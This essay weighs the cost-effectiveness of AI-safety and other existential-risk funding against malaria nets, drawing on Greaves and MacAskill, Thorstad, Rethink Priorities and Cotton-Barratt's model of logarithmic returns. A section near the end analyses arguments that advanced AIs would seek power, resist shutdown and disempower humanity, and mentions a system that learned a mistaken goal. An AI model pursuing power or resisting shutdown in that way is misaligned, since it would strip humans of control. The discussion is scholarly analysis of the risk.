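The same reasoning suggests that saving lives now could have permanent effects. In the 2025 version of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden consider a package that costs about $45,000 per life saved: $5,000 for nets and $40,000 of new capital for the person saved, to keep capital per worker unchanged. A $100 donation saves 0.0022 lives, which raises a population of eight billion by about 3 parts in 10 trillion. If that proportional increase is permanent and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, the $100 adds about 275 billion lives. This is over 1,000 times the figure for pandemic preparedness and about a quarter of the figure for AI.

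Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to take this number literally, because it depends on today's patterns of wages and family size persisting indefinitely. It is more useful as a test of the method. Multiplying by 10²⁴ makes almost any effect look enormous once it is counted as permanent, so the case for work to prevent extinction has to rest on confidence that its effects would last. Extinction is a strong candidate for a permanent effect, because we can expect it to last without a theory of how people will behave in a million years.

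### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The reduction in risk per dollar is the least certain input, but for AI the margin for error is large. On the restricted estimate, spending $1 billion on AI risk would do as much good as spending it on nets if it reduced existential risk by 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which is 4,000 times larger. On the main estimate, a reduction of 1 in 4 million trillion would be enough, an effect too small for any study to detect or rule out.

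A wide margin doesn't help if the spending makes matters worse. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) is unsure whether the AI safety community has done good overall, because its warnings may have alerted less scrupulous people to how powerful AI could be. He notes that the rationality community, a group with a long-standing interest in AI risk, played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a grant's expected effect is negative, a larger future increases the expected harm.

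The numbers for asteroids and pandemics also include guesses. Newberry calls the 5% for asteroids a "place-holder". Newberry chose it because there was little evidence on how well deflection or shelters would work, and because discussing deflection in detail might help someone misuse it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed their 1%. Astronomers can, however, count asteroids and check how much of the sky they have searched.

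AI has nothing comparable. Surveys give some idea of how large experts think the risk is. In one, 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for an existential catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% to be cautious. But that caution applies only to the size of the risk. The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes is their own judgement, and they write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates. They made this claim when the only major foundation with a focus on advanced AI was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and they describe this neglect as crucial to their argument.

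Nobody can measure a programme's effect on existential risk with a randomised trial, because that would require several copies of the world. NunoSempere recommends measuring earlier steps instead, such as research papers or influence on policy. A fellowship for new researchers could compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, pooling several years of applicants to get a large enough sample. Evaluators could then estimate the chance of success at each further step between a trained researcher and an averted catastrophe. This would be useful because it could expose programmes that achieve nothing. But calculating lives saved per dollar would still require guessing how much a researcher or a new law reduces the risk.

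NunoSempere also makes a top-down estimate, which supposes that the whole AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. He estimates what the community has cost from its size (300 to 10,000 people), the annual cost per person ($70,000 to $150,000) and the average career length so far (three to seven years). This gives a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption works out at $10 billion for the same reduction, which is more pessimistic than the whole range. That is mildly reassuring, but the estimate relies on a guess about how much the community has reduced risk, which is the very thing in question. NunoSempere posted the work in July 2026 but had done it some years earlier.

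Other writers have published new figures since 2025, but no new measurements of what the money achieves. *Introducing Impact List* (2026) introduces a website that ranks philanthropists by the number of lives their donations are expected to save. According to a commenter, the site's figure for AI safety is $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $120 million for 0.01 percentage points. The commenter thought this agreed well with an earlier median of $2.5 million per one-in-a-million. But language models did most of the research for the site and drew heavily on work by effective altruists, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

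Some of the figures in circulation are what somebody would be willing to pay for risk reduction, not estimates of what spending achieves. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* uses a risk reduction of 2.17 in 10 trillion per dollar, or about $460 million for 0.01 percentage points. That is the median of a collection of "bars", meaning the least that a project should achieve to deserve funding. NunoSempere reports a bar of $100 million to $1 billion for 0.01 percentage points, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. He suspects that people have often confused what risk reduction is worth with what it costs, and have overvalued projects as a result.

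New estimates can also contain plain mistakes. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, published by Hazem in April 2026, used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Hazem had used Claude to find sources and could not say where the 0.75% came from. He left the article up with a correction, and now endorses it only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions.

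In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he models, without assuming 10²⁴ future lives, or even 10¹⁴. How much to spend still depends on how effective the spending is.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that if the evidence is too thin to act on, society could fund research into which projects reduce risk, or invest the money and spend it when more is known. Suppose that no project beats bed nets on present evidence, but that further research would probably identify a much better one. Funding the research could then be better than buying nets, provided that later governments or donors act on the findings. This is a good argument for studying fellowships, laws and asteroid searches, where results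 can be observed, but it is weaker for AI, where researchers would have to estimate a project's effect on a catastrophe that will happen once or not at all.

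## Is the value of reducing existential risk really astronomical?

Existing funding can change a donor's choice only if risk reduction is better than the alternatives by a fairly small margin. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a dollar for AI safety does 40 trillion times as much good as a dollar for malaria nets. Even if earlier funding had reduced the value of the next AI safety dollar to a billionth of that, it would still do 40,000 times as much good as a dollar for nets. But if the early dollars did only ten times as much good as the alternatives, the advantage disappears once a new dollar does a tenth as much good as they did.

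Several objections would shrink the lead to something like that size. Most of them accept that future people matter as much as present ones.

### If the danger never passes

Greaves and MacAskill multiply a fall in this century's risk by all the lives that might follow. But if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive each later one. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows how much this matters, using a model that Ord introduced in *The Precipice*.

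Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century, the same for ever. The expected value of the future is then

*v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value. If humanity gets through the present century, it has that century's value plus the expected value of all the later ones, which makes *v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r*. Now suppose that some programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of getting through rises by *f × r*, so the programme is worth

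*f × r × v/r = f × v*

The gain doesn't depend on *r*, because *r* cancels out. If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the programme lowers the risk from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries of value. If *r* is 2%, survival is worth 50 centuries, but the same proportional cut lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is still 0.1 centuries. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would gain just one century of value.

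In this model, a higher starting risk doesn't change the value of reducing the risk by a given proportion, and it lowers the value of reducing it by a fixed amount. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times more if the risk starts at 0.2% than if it starts at 20%, because the people saved can expect a much longer future. This contradicts the view, common among pessimists, that a high risk makes the work more valuable.

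Even a tenth of a century amounts to a billion lives, at ten billion lives per century. But the astronomical view runs into trouble when we calculate the good done per dollar. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If survival is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, that work saves an expected 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so AI safety does only about twice as much good per dollar.

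A pessimist could answer that the same amount of money reduces risk by more when the risk is higher. If AI accounted for half of the 20%, and $1 billion removed 1% of AI's share, the risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points. AI safety would then do 200 times as much good as nets. That is a large lead, but further spending could plausibly shrink it.

Thorstad also tries changing the model so that later centuries are worth more than this one, because more people are alive or they live better. If value grows in proportion to time, the 10% cut is worth 0.5 centuries at 20% risk. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60 centuries. At a constant risk of 0.2%, cubic growth would make it worth about 75 million centuries. Growth therefore makes the cut astronomically valuable mainly if the risk is low. Thorstad also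 doubts that cubic growth will happen, since demographers expect the population to shrink and expansion into space would have to begin soon to make much difference.

Work today might also lower the risk in every future century, but even this adds little value if the risk remains high. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century.

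In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad criticises calculations that focus on cumulative risk, the total over a very long time, instead of the risk in one period. Raising the chance of surviving this century is very different from raising the chance of surviving the next million years. For humanity to have even a 1% chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about 0.05% a century.

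### If the danger does pass

All this changes if risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. This hypothesis is called the time of perils, a phrase that comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the danger lasts for one century at risk *r* and then falls permanently to *s*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

*f × r × v/s*

With *r* at 20%, *f* at 10% and *s* at 0.01%, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0001 = 200 centuries, or 2,000 times the gain under constant risk. The table uses Thorstad's general formula to show how the gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far it falls. Each entry is the number of centuries gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

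| Risk per century afterwards | 1 dangerous century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

The period of danger has to be short as well as temporary. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did this weekend.

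Greaves and MacAskill's figures depend on a fall in risk of this kind. At a risk of 0.01% per century, humanity would last about 10,000 more centuries. With ten billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁴ lives, which is their restricted estimate. Their main estimate relies on a small chance that people fill the Solar System for 100 million centuries, which would require the risk to fall to roughly one in 100 million per century.

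Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.01%, and the total risk this century at one in six. For the total to fall even to 0.01%, humanity would therefore have to remove nearly all the danger it creates for itself. Thorstad considers three ways this might happen and finds none convincing.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord writes of civilisational virtues, such as patience and unity, which humanity as a whole might acquire even if individuals stayed much the same. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would reduce risk by the required factor of about 2,000. India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's population, and even a country with only 5% would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk if it came to act for everybody rather than just its own people.

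A more developed argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model. As people get richer, they value further consumption less and staying alive more, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and research from consumer goods into safety. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but points out that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas pessimists worry mostly about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, but countries have a strong incentive to leave that spending to others, and pessimists themselves complain that the world neglects it.

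Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but natural risks make up very little of the total existential risk. Thorstad thinks an AI able to take over the Earth could probably also deal with a colony on Mars, and that people who released a pandemic could probably send it there. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but those are millennia in the future.

Thorstad mentions advanced AI as a way out of danger only in a footnote, where he sets it aside as too large a subject. This is a serious gap, because many people who work on existential risk expect the danger to end this way, with an AI that shares human goals defending against hostile AI, engineered diseases and much else.

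*Charting the precipice*, David Bernard's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that that version of the hypothesis may need. Some concern the present danger, such as the premise that misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, will be deployed and seek power. Others are that aligned AI will be able to solve the other existential risks and keep them solved, and that the lives of animals will not make the future bad overall. Even aligned AI might, for example, speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, or political obstacles might prevent people from using it well. Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give this version of the hypothesis a low probability, and that anyone relying on it alone should be comfortable acting on a chance below 1%.

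If eighteen independent premises were each 90% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 15%. At 77% each, it would be just under 1%. But the 1% figure is best read as a warning against confidence, because these premises are not independent. Bernard also says that some may be unnecessary and does not defend a probability for any of them. And the future does not lose all its value when one of them fails. For instance, if AI turns out to be easy to align, there is less risk to reduce now but probably a longer future to protect.

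Reducing risk this century can also be highly valuable even if risk is unlikely to fall afterwards. If there is a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, the 10% cut gains about 2.1 centuries, which is still 20 times the constant-risk result. Rethink Priorities quotes a supporter of the hypothesis who argues similarly that if civilisation has a better than even chance of becoming very safe, its expected lifetime is nearly as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain.

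The range of possible answers is enormous. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, by Arvo Muñoz Morán, extends Ord's model to combine different paths for risk with different paths for value. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, a philosopher who worked on the same project, reports that the future is 110 million times as valuable under a time of perils with cubic growth as under constant risk with no growth. Muñoz Morán also found that the value of a programme depends greatly on how long it keeps the risk down, so a law that Congress repeals after five years is worth much less than one that lasts a century.

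Thorstad's model therefore shows that the astronomical figures depend on a lasting fall in risk, which people who use the figures have to argue for. It does not prove that risk reduction has only modest value. Someone who gives such a fall a 1% probability should divide the figures by about 100. They would have to be far more confident that the danger will never pass to bring the figures down to the level of bed nets.

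### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

A donor might accept those calculations and still refuse to act on them, because so much of the value comes from unlikely outcomes. In an expected value calculation, halving the probability of a payoff and doubling its size cancel out at every scale, so a large enough payoff can justify giving up any certain benefit for a chance at it, however small that chance is.

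Philosophers call this implication fanaticism. Thornley, summarising Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, gives the example of a charity whose project is probably physically impossible. The project would do so much good if it worked that its expected value is higher than that of a reliable charity. Most people would still choose the reliable charity, and *In Defence of Moderation* concludes that they have little reason to change their minds.

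It is hard to find a consistent rule that agrees with them, though. Suppose somebody can certainly save 1,000 lives. It would surely be better to have a 99.9% chance of saving a million. It also seems better to lower the probability by another tenth of 1% and multiply the lives by a thousand again. After 20,000 such trades, the chance of saving anybody is about 1 in 500 million. Somebody who prefers the original 1,000 lives has to reject one of the trades, and so has to say that at some point no payoff, however large, makes up for a very slightly lower probability. (The other option is to accept every trade but deny that the last gamble is better than the first, which is no more comfortable.)

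Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities at issue are not tiny enough for this to matter. They point out that people wear seat belts and cycle helmets to protect against accidents that are extremely unlikely on any particular trip. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so it is like picking up a free lottery ticket, whereas giving up a donation that would have saved a child is a much greater sacrifice. The essay also criticises Greaves and MacAskill for measuring the danger by distance travelled. The chance of a crash in the next mile is minute, but most people who wear seat belts are following a habit that protects them over a lifetime of driving.

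The reply works better for a society than for a single donor. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, and governments routinely pay to remove risks of that size. A $1 million grant has a 1 in 100 million chance. If the grant's value also depends on a 0.1% chance that people settle the Solar System, the chance of success falls to 1 in 100 billion. A donor who sets aside the chance of settlement is left with something like the restricted estimate, where the lead over nets is a factor of 4,000.

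### What risk-averse donors should do

Expected value is not the only rule available. Clatterbuck distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion, and they pull in different directions.

Some people give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, so they usually favour existential risk work even more than somebody who simply maximises expected value. Others want their own money to make a difference and dislike options that will probably achieve nothing or might do harm, which favours malaria nets. Still others dislike betting when nobody knows the odds, which also favours nets, along with research that would make the odds clearer.

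Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes a rule that Clatterbuck and her colleague Laura Duffy built to represent the wish to make a difference. It adapts the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory and gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability. Suppose that the rule squares the probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives is then worth 0.001² × 1,000,000 = 1 life instead of 1,000. For $1 billion of AI safety work with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, squaring the probability divides the expected value by 100,000. On the restricted estimate, the work goes from 4,000 times as valuable as nets to 0.04 times as valuable.

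If the same rule applies to how well the whole world goes, rather than to the difference a donor makes, it can have the opposite effect. Increasing humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 82% raises its square from 0.64 to about 0.67. The gain is 0.032 instead of 0.02, so safety becomes about 60% more valuable.

But extinction may not be the worst outcome. Clatterbuck mentions a lasting dictatorship run by AI, factory farming on a greater scale and the mistreatment of huge numbers of digital minds. Someone determined to avoid those outcomes might not want to make survival more likely. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, examines an argument of this kind. On this argument, we should be cautious when choosing for future people because we do not know what risks they would accept, and this caution counts against efforts to prevent extinction.

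Duffy also asked how existential risk work compares with nets if only the next few generations (120 to 180 years) count. Her model for Rethink Priorities covers 12 hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each. They differ in the chance that they have any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of that effect. She measures risk in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

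Nets avert the loss of about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. Leaving out three projects that Duffy considers implausible, existential risk work averts the loss of between 13 and 844 years per $1,000, or 0.7 to 44 times as many. It does about ten times as much good as nets if it removes 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion. Clatterbuck reports that researchers' estimates for effective projects usually fall between 0.1 and 10 basis points per $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for AI is at the bottom of that range, where the work would do only about half as much good as nets.

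Duffy's results depend heavily on the chance that a project makes things worse. If a project has a 45% chance of raising the risk when it has any effect, even slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm gives it a negative value. Projects that are 90% likely to help can withstand more caution, but most of the plausible ones then come within a factor of ten of nets. A cautious donor should therefore look for work that is unlikely to backfire. Clatterbuck suggests protective equipment and air filtration, which would be useful even if no extinction-level pandemic came. Searching for dangerous viruses might prevent a worse disaster, but what it finds could help someone cause one.

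The choice of benchmark matters too. With Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much animals can suffer, campaigns to free hens from cages avert the equivalent of 1,132 years per $1,000, more than any of the existential risk projects that Duffy considers possible. The figure falls to 73 years if the estimates for hens are much lower.

Being modestly more cost-effective than bed nets can still be a good reason to spend more on reducing existential risk. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to the far future, supports spending much more on catastrophic risk than governments now do. Such analysis would not justify unlimited spending, because the benefits it counts are finite and ordinary in scale.

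### Would the future be good?

Saving 10²⁴ lives is valuable only if those lives are worth living. Mogensen adds, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, that even if we are confident the future will be good, how much weight we should give to preventing extinction relative to other priorities may depend on exactly how good it will be.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may have no idea whether the far future would be good or bad. People now live longer than their ancestors and have arguably become more humane, but such trends may not continue for millions of years. Philip Tetlock spent 20 years studying political and economic forecasts and found that experts' predictions five years ahead were little better than chance. Forecasts of population and climate rarely extend much beyond a century. The paper also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's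 argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it.

The paper adds that if we really knew nothing, we should consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely. The expected value of the far future would then fall from 10²⁸ to zero. Preventing extinction would still save the people who would otherwise die in the catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $12,500 per life, about three times the cost of saving a life with nets.

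The result holds only if good and bad futures balance exactly. If a good future has a 51% chance and an equally bad one 49%, the expected value is 2% of what it would be if a good future were certain. On the restricted estimate, AI safety would still do about 80 times as much good as nets. Even a very small reason for optimism is therefore enough to restore most of the case for reducing existential risk, though an equally small reason for pessimism would make survival look disastrous.

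*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives a reason for optimism. Future people, or whatever beings replace them, will probably care about things we value or things we consider neutral, and are very unlikely to seek exactly what we consider bad. If they can shape the world as they like, the result should therefore be good more often than bad. The essay does not rely on future generations correcting our mistakes, because beings that did not care to do so would probably control the worst futures.

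Beings that pursue something neutral can still do great harm. People who keep hens in cages, for example, do not do so because they value suffering. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* concludes that the expected value depends mainly on extreme outcomes, which are the hardest to assess, and that we must also consider what would happen to wild animals without us and whether aliens or AI would take our place. The argument from shared values gives reason to think a good future is somewhat more likely than a bad one. That is enough for the expected-value case, but not for treating the average future life as clearly good.

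The poor record of forecasting is a weaker objection to the claim that we can predict our effects on survival, because extinction is permanent. A donor still needs to know whether a project will reduce the risk at all, and whether humanity will then remain safe. Preventing one disaster achieves little if another would follow within a few centuries anyway. But if dangers are concentrated in the present period, preventing a disaster now is more like vaccinating a baby, which adds decades of life because most of childhood is much safer than infancy.

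### How large is the risk from AI?

The lead of 4,000 on the restricted estimate comes from AI, so it also depends on whether AI is dangerous. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), Thorstad challenged one of the main reasons for thinking it is.

The argument he criticises begins with the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to cure cancer or make money would do better with more computers and influence, and it could do neither if somebody switched it off. Many writers infer that advanced AIs will tend to seek power and may permanently take it from humanity.

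Thorstad replies that an agent does not always pursue what is useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity's existence, one has to show that AIs will pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowers humanity.

Thorstad finds this missing from a well-known mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They model an agent that moves between states and receives rewards for being in them. Being switched off is a state that leads nowhere else, so it leaves the agent with fewer options than staying on does. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states make staying on the better choice. Thorstad imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the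 agent counts sheep forever. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. Either the danger has an easy solution, or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He adds that the many ways of harming an old lady do not make a person more likely to harm her when deciding whether to help her across the street.

Thorstad also doubts that training will produce AIs with badly mistaken goals. Researchers have seen simple systems learn the wrong goal, including one that collected keys instead of opening chests, but he thinks language models understand human values too well to go wrong so badly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

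The criticism of the theorem is persuasive, but the evidence from GPT-4o is weak. A model's answer in conversation shows that it can state what people consider right, not how it would act while pursuing a long and difficult task. A flaw in an argument for danger is also not evidence of safety. Thorstad appropriately concludes only that the leading arguments do not establish the risk, and that this may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes.

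If AI is a tenth as dangerous as Greaves and MacAskill assume, and $1 billion removes the same share of the risk, the money does a tenth as much good. For AI safety to do only as much good per dollar as nets on the restricted estimate, the risk this century would have to be 1 in 4 million instead of their 1 in 1,000. On the main estimate it would have to be about 1 in 40,000 trillion, and no argument about how AIs behave could justify confidence in a risk that low. Doubts about AI matter much more once another objection has cut AI safety's lead over nets to a factor of 200 or two.

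For each objection, the table shows the good done by Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion for AI safety as a multiple of the good done by nets, if one accepts only that objection. Nets do better where the figure is below 1.

| Objection | Effect on the lead | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴ lives) | Main estimate (10²⁴ lives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4,000 | 40 trillion |
| Risk stays at 20% in every century, with no growth in value | Many orders of magnitude | 2 | 2 |
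| The same, but with a 1% chance that risk falls as far as each estimate requires | Constant factor of about 100 | 40 | 400 billion |
| Constant risk, but lower than 20% by the same proportion in every century | Not at all, compared with constant 20% risk | 2 | 2 |
| Remote chances of settling space do not count | Not at all on the restricted estimate, many orders of magnitude on the main one | 4,000 | 4,000 |
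| Donors should square the probability of making a difference | Many orders of magnitude | 0.04 | 400,000 |
| A bad future is exactly as likely as an equally good one | Many orders of magnitude | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A good future has a probability of 51%, an equally bad one 49% | Constant factor of 50 | 80 | 800 billion |
| AI is a tenth as dangerous this century | Constant factor of 10 | 400 | 4 trillion |

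## How existing funding affects the value of the next dollar

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety dates from a time when very few people funded the work. Whether AI safety is still a better use of the next dollar than malaria nets or pandemic work depends on how much less good a dollar does in a better-funded field.

### The three-factor formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

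- Scale is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- Solvability, or tractability, is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, because the other units cancel. "Percentage of the problem solved" is on the bottom of the first fraction and the top of the second, and "percentage increase in resources" is on the bottom of the second and the top of the third. The formula is true by definition, so the only difficulty is estimating the factors.

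Neglectedness is one divided by current resources. If a field has $10 million a year, one more dollar increases its resources by one part in 10 million. If it has $1 billion, the same dollar increases them by one part in a billion, a hundredth as much. Suppose solving a problem completely would save a million lives, and doubling its $10 million budget would solve 1% of it. The extra $10 million would then save 10,000 lives at $1,000 each. If the budget were already $1 billion and doubling it still solved 1%, each life would cost $100,000.

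80,000 Hours scores problems on scale, neglectedness and solvability, where two extra points mean ten times as much good, and adds the scores together. Eliminating a 1% risk of extinction gets 14 points for scale, and eliminating a 0.001% risk gets 8. A problem that receives $10 billion a year gets 2 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $10 million gets 8. If both risks are equally solvable, a 1% risk that receives $10 billion a year ties with a 0.001% risk that receives $10 million, because it is a thousand times larger but also receives a thousand times as much money.

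A low neglectedness score is therefore not in itself a reason to avoid a problem. Existing funding reduces what the next dollar achieves, but it isn't a cost to the new donor, and a large enough or solvable enough problem can make up for the reduction.

The scores are rough, so 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. It also assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Without some minimum, a problem that nobody had ever funded would look infinitely neglected, and a dollar spent on it infinitely valuable.

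### Logarithmic returns

The formula is easiest to use if solvability stays the same as funding grows, so that every doubling of resources solves the same amount of the problem. These are logarithmic returns, which 80,000 Hours considers the most likely pattern. If *S* is total spending and *k* is a constant for the problem, the benefit so far is

*B = k × ln(S)*

Doubling *S* always adds *k* × ln(2), or about 0.69*k*. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

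*dB/dS = k/S*

When a field has ten times the funding, the next dollar therefore does a tenth as much good. The good done by earlier dollars is unchanged, so a field can have done an enormous amount of good and still be a poor place for the next donation.

The tenfold rule holds for gifts that are small compared with the field. A $10 million gift adds 0.69*k* to a field that has spent $10 million and about 0.095*k* to one that has spent $100 million. The gift adds about seven times as much to the smaller field, instead of ten, because it doubles that field's total spending and uses up some of the best opportunities itself.

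### Problems of unknown cost

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave an argument for expecting this pattern. He considered problems that people need to solve only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor or precisely describing human values. In his model, spending on each problem achieves nothing until the total reaches that problem's threshold, and then it solves the whole problem.

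If we know the threshold, returns are far from smooth. But for many problems we don't know it even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for this degree of ignorance, which you meet if, for every amount X, you would put the chance that the cost lies between X and 10X at 30% or less. Somebody that uncertain has little reason to think a cost between $200 million and $400 million much more likely than one between $2 billion and $4 billion. If every doubling within the plausible range is equally likely to contain the threshold, every doubling of spending within that range adds the same chance of success. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though the actual result will be all or nothing.

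If *x* is the lowest plausible cost and *y* the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

*ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)*

Suppose the cost of success is between $100 million and $100 billion. That range contains about ten doublings, so if they are equally likely, each has about a 10% chance of containing the cost. (This is slightly more confident than the test allows, since each factor of ten has a 33% chance.) After $1 billion has been spent, another $10 million adds ln(1.01)/ln(1,000), or 0.14 percentage points, to the chance of success. After $10 billion, the same $10 million adds a tenth as much.

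Those figures are the chances before anyone began work. A donor who arrives after $1 billion has failed to solve the problem knows that solving it costs more than that. The same $10 million then has a 0.22% chance of solving it. After $10 billion without success, the chance is about 0.04%. The chance falls only about fivefold when past spending rises tenfold, because the further failure also rules out more of the plausible costs, which makes each remaining one more likely.

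| Spent so far | Chance of success by then | Added by another $10 million, judged at the start | Added by another $10 million, if still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| $1 billion | 33% | 0.14 points | 0.22 points |
| $10 billion | 67% | 0.014 points | 0.04 points |
| $30 billion | 83% | 0.005 points | 0.03 points |

Above about $37 billion, the figures in the last column would begin to rise again, because the model guarantees a solution by $100 billion. Real problems seldom come with such a guarantee, and some turn out to be impossible. Cotton-Barratt also describes a version for complete ignorance, with no upper limit on the cost, in which the chance that one more dollar brings success after *z* dollars have failed is a constant divided by *z*. The tenfold rule then holds exactly, even for donors who know that earlier work has failed.

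### Fields with many problems

Most causes, including AI safety, contain many problems, so the value of funding them does not depend on a single breakthrough. Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally worth solving. If people start with the cheapest, the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves ten more and the next $1 billion solves the last ten. Solving each group costs ten times as much as solving the one before and does the same amount of good.

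Cotton-Barratt shows that, more generally, actual as well as expected returns are roughly logarithmic if the problems' costs vary by several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single problem is worth far more than the rest.

Returns can be roughly logarithmic even if funders do not know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each requiring 5% more effort than the last, with researchers dividing their effort equally among all those still unsolved. A unit of effort was about a quarter as valuable after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, its value fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the logarithmic factor of two, because few problems were left and each received more attention. With 200 problems, and so a much wider range of difficulty,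 the factor was 1.9. He doubts that the slower decline matters much in practice, since research usually raises new questions as it answers old ones.

### How well the pattern fits

If a field's resources grow by a steady percentage each year and returns are logarithmic, its achievements should grow by a steady amount each year. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds this pattern in American medicine, where the total number of approved drugs has risen roughly in a straight line while resources have grown exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had described the same pattern for major scientific discoveries in 1978, but Cotton-Barratt learned of this only after working out his own model.

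This is reasonable support for a rule of thumb, but it doesn't isolate the effect of funding. As Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, drug approvals could have stayed flat for reasons other than researchers having made the easy discoveries first. He also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of leading contributors to a field with the total number. The number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields but with its square root in young ones, so returns diminished more slowly in young fields. It is unclear how well the number of leading contributors measures progress.

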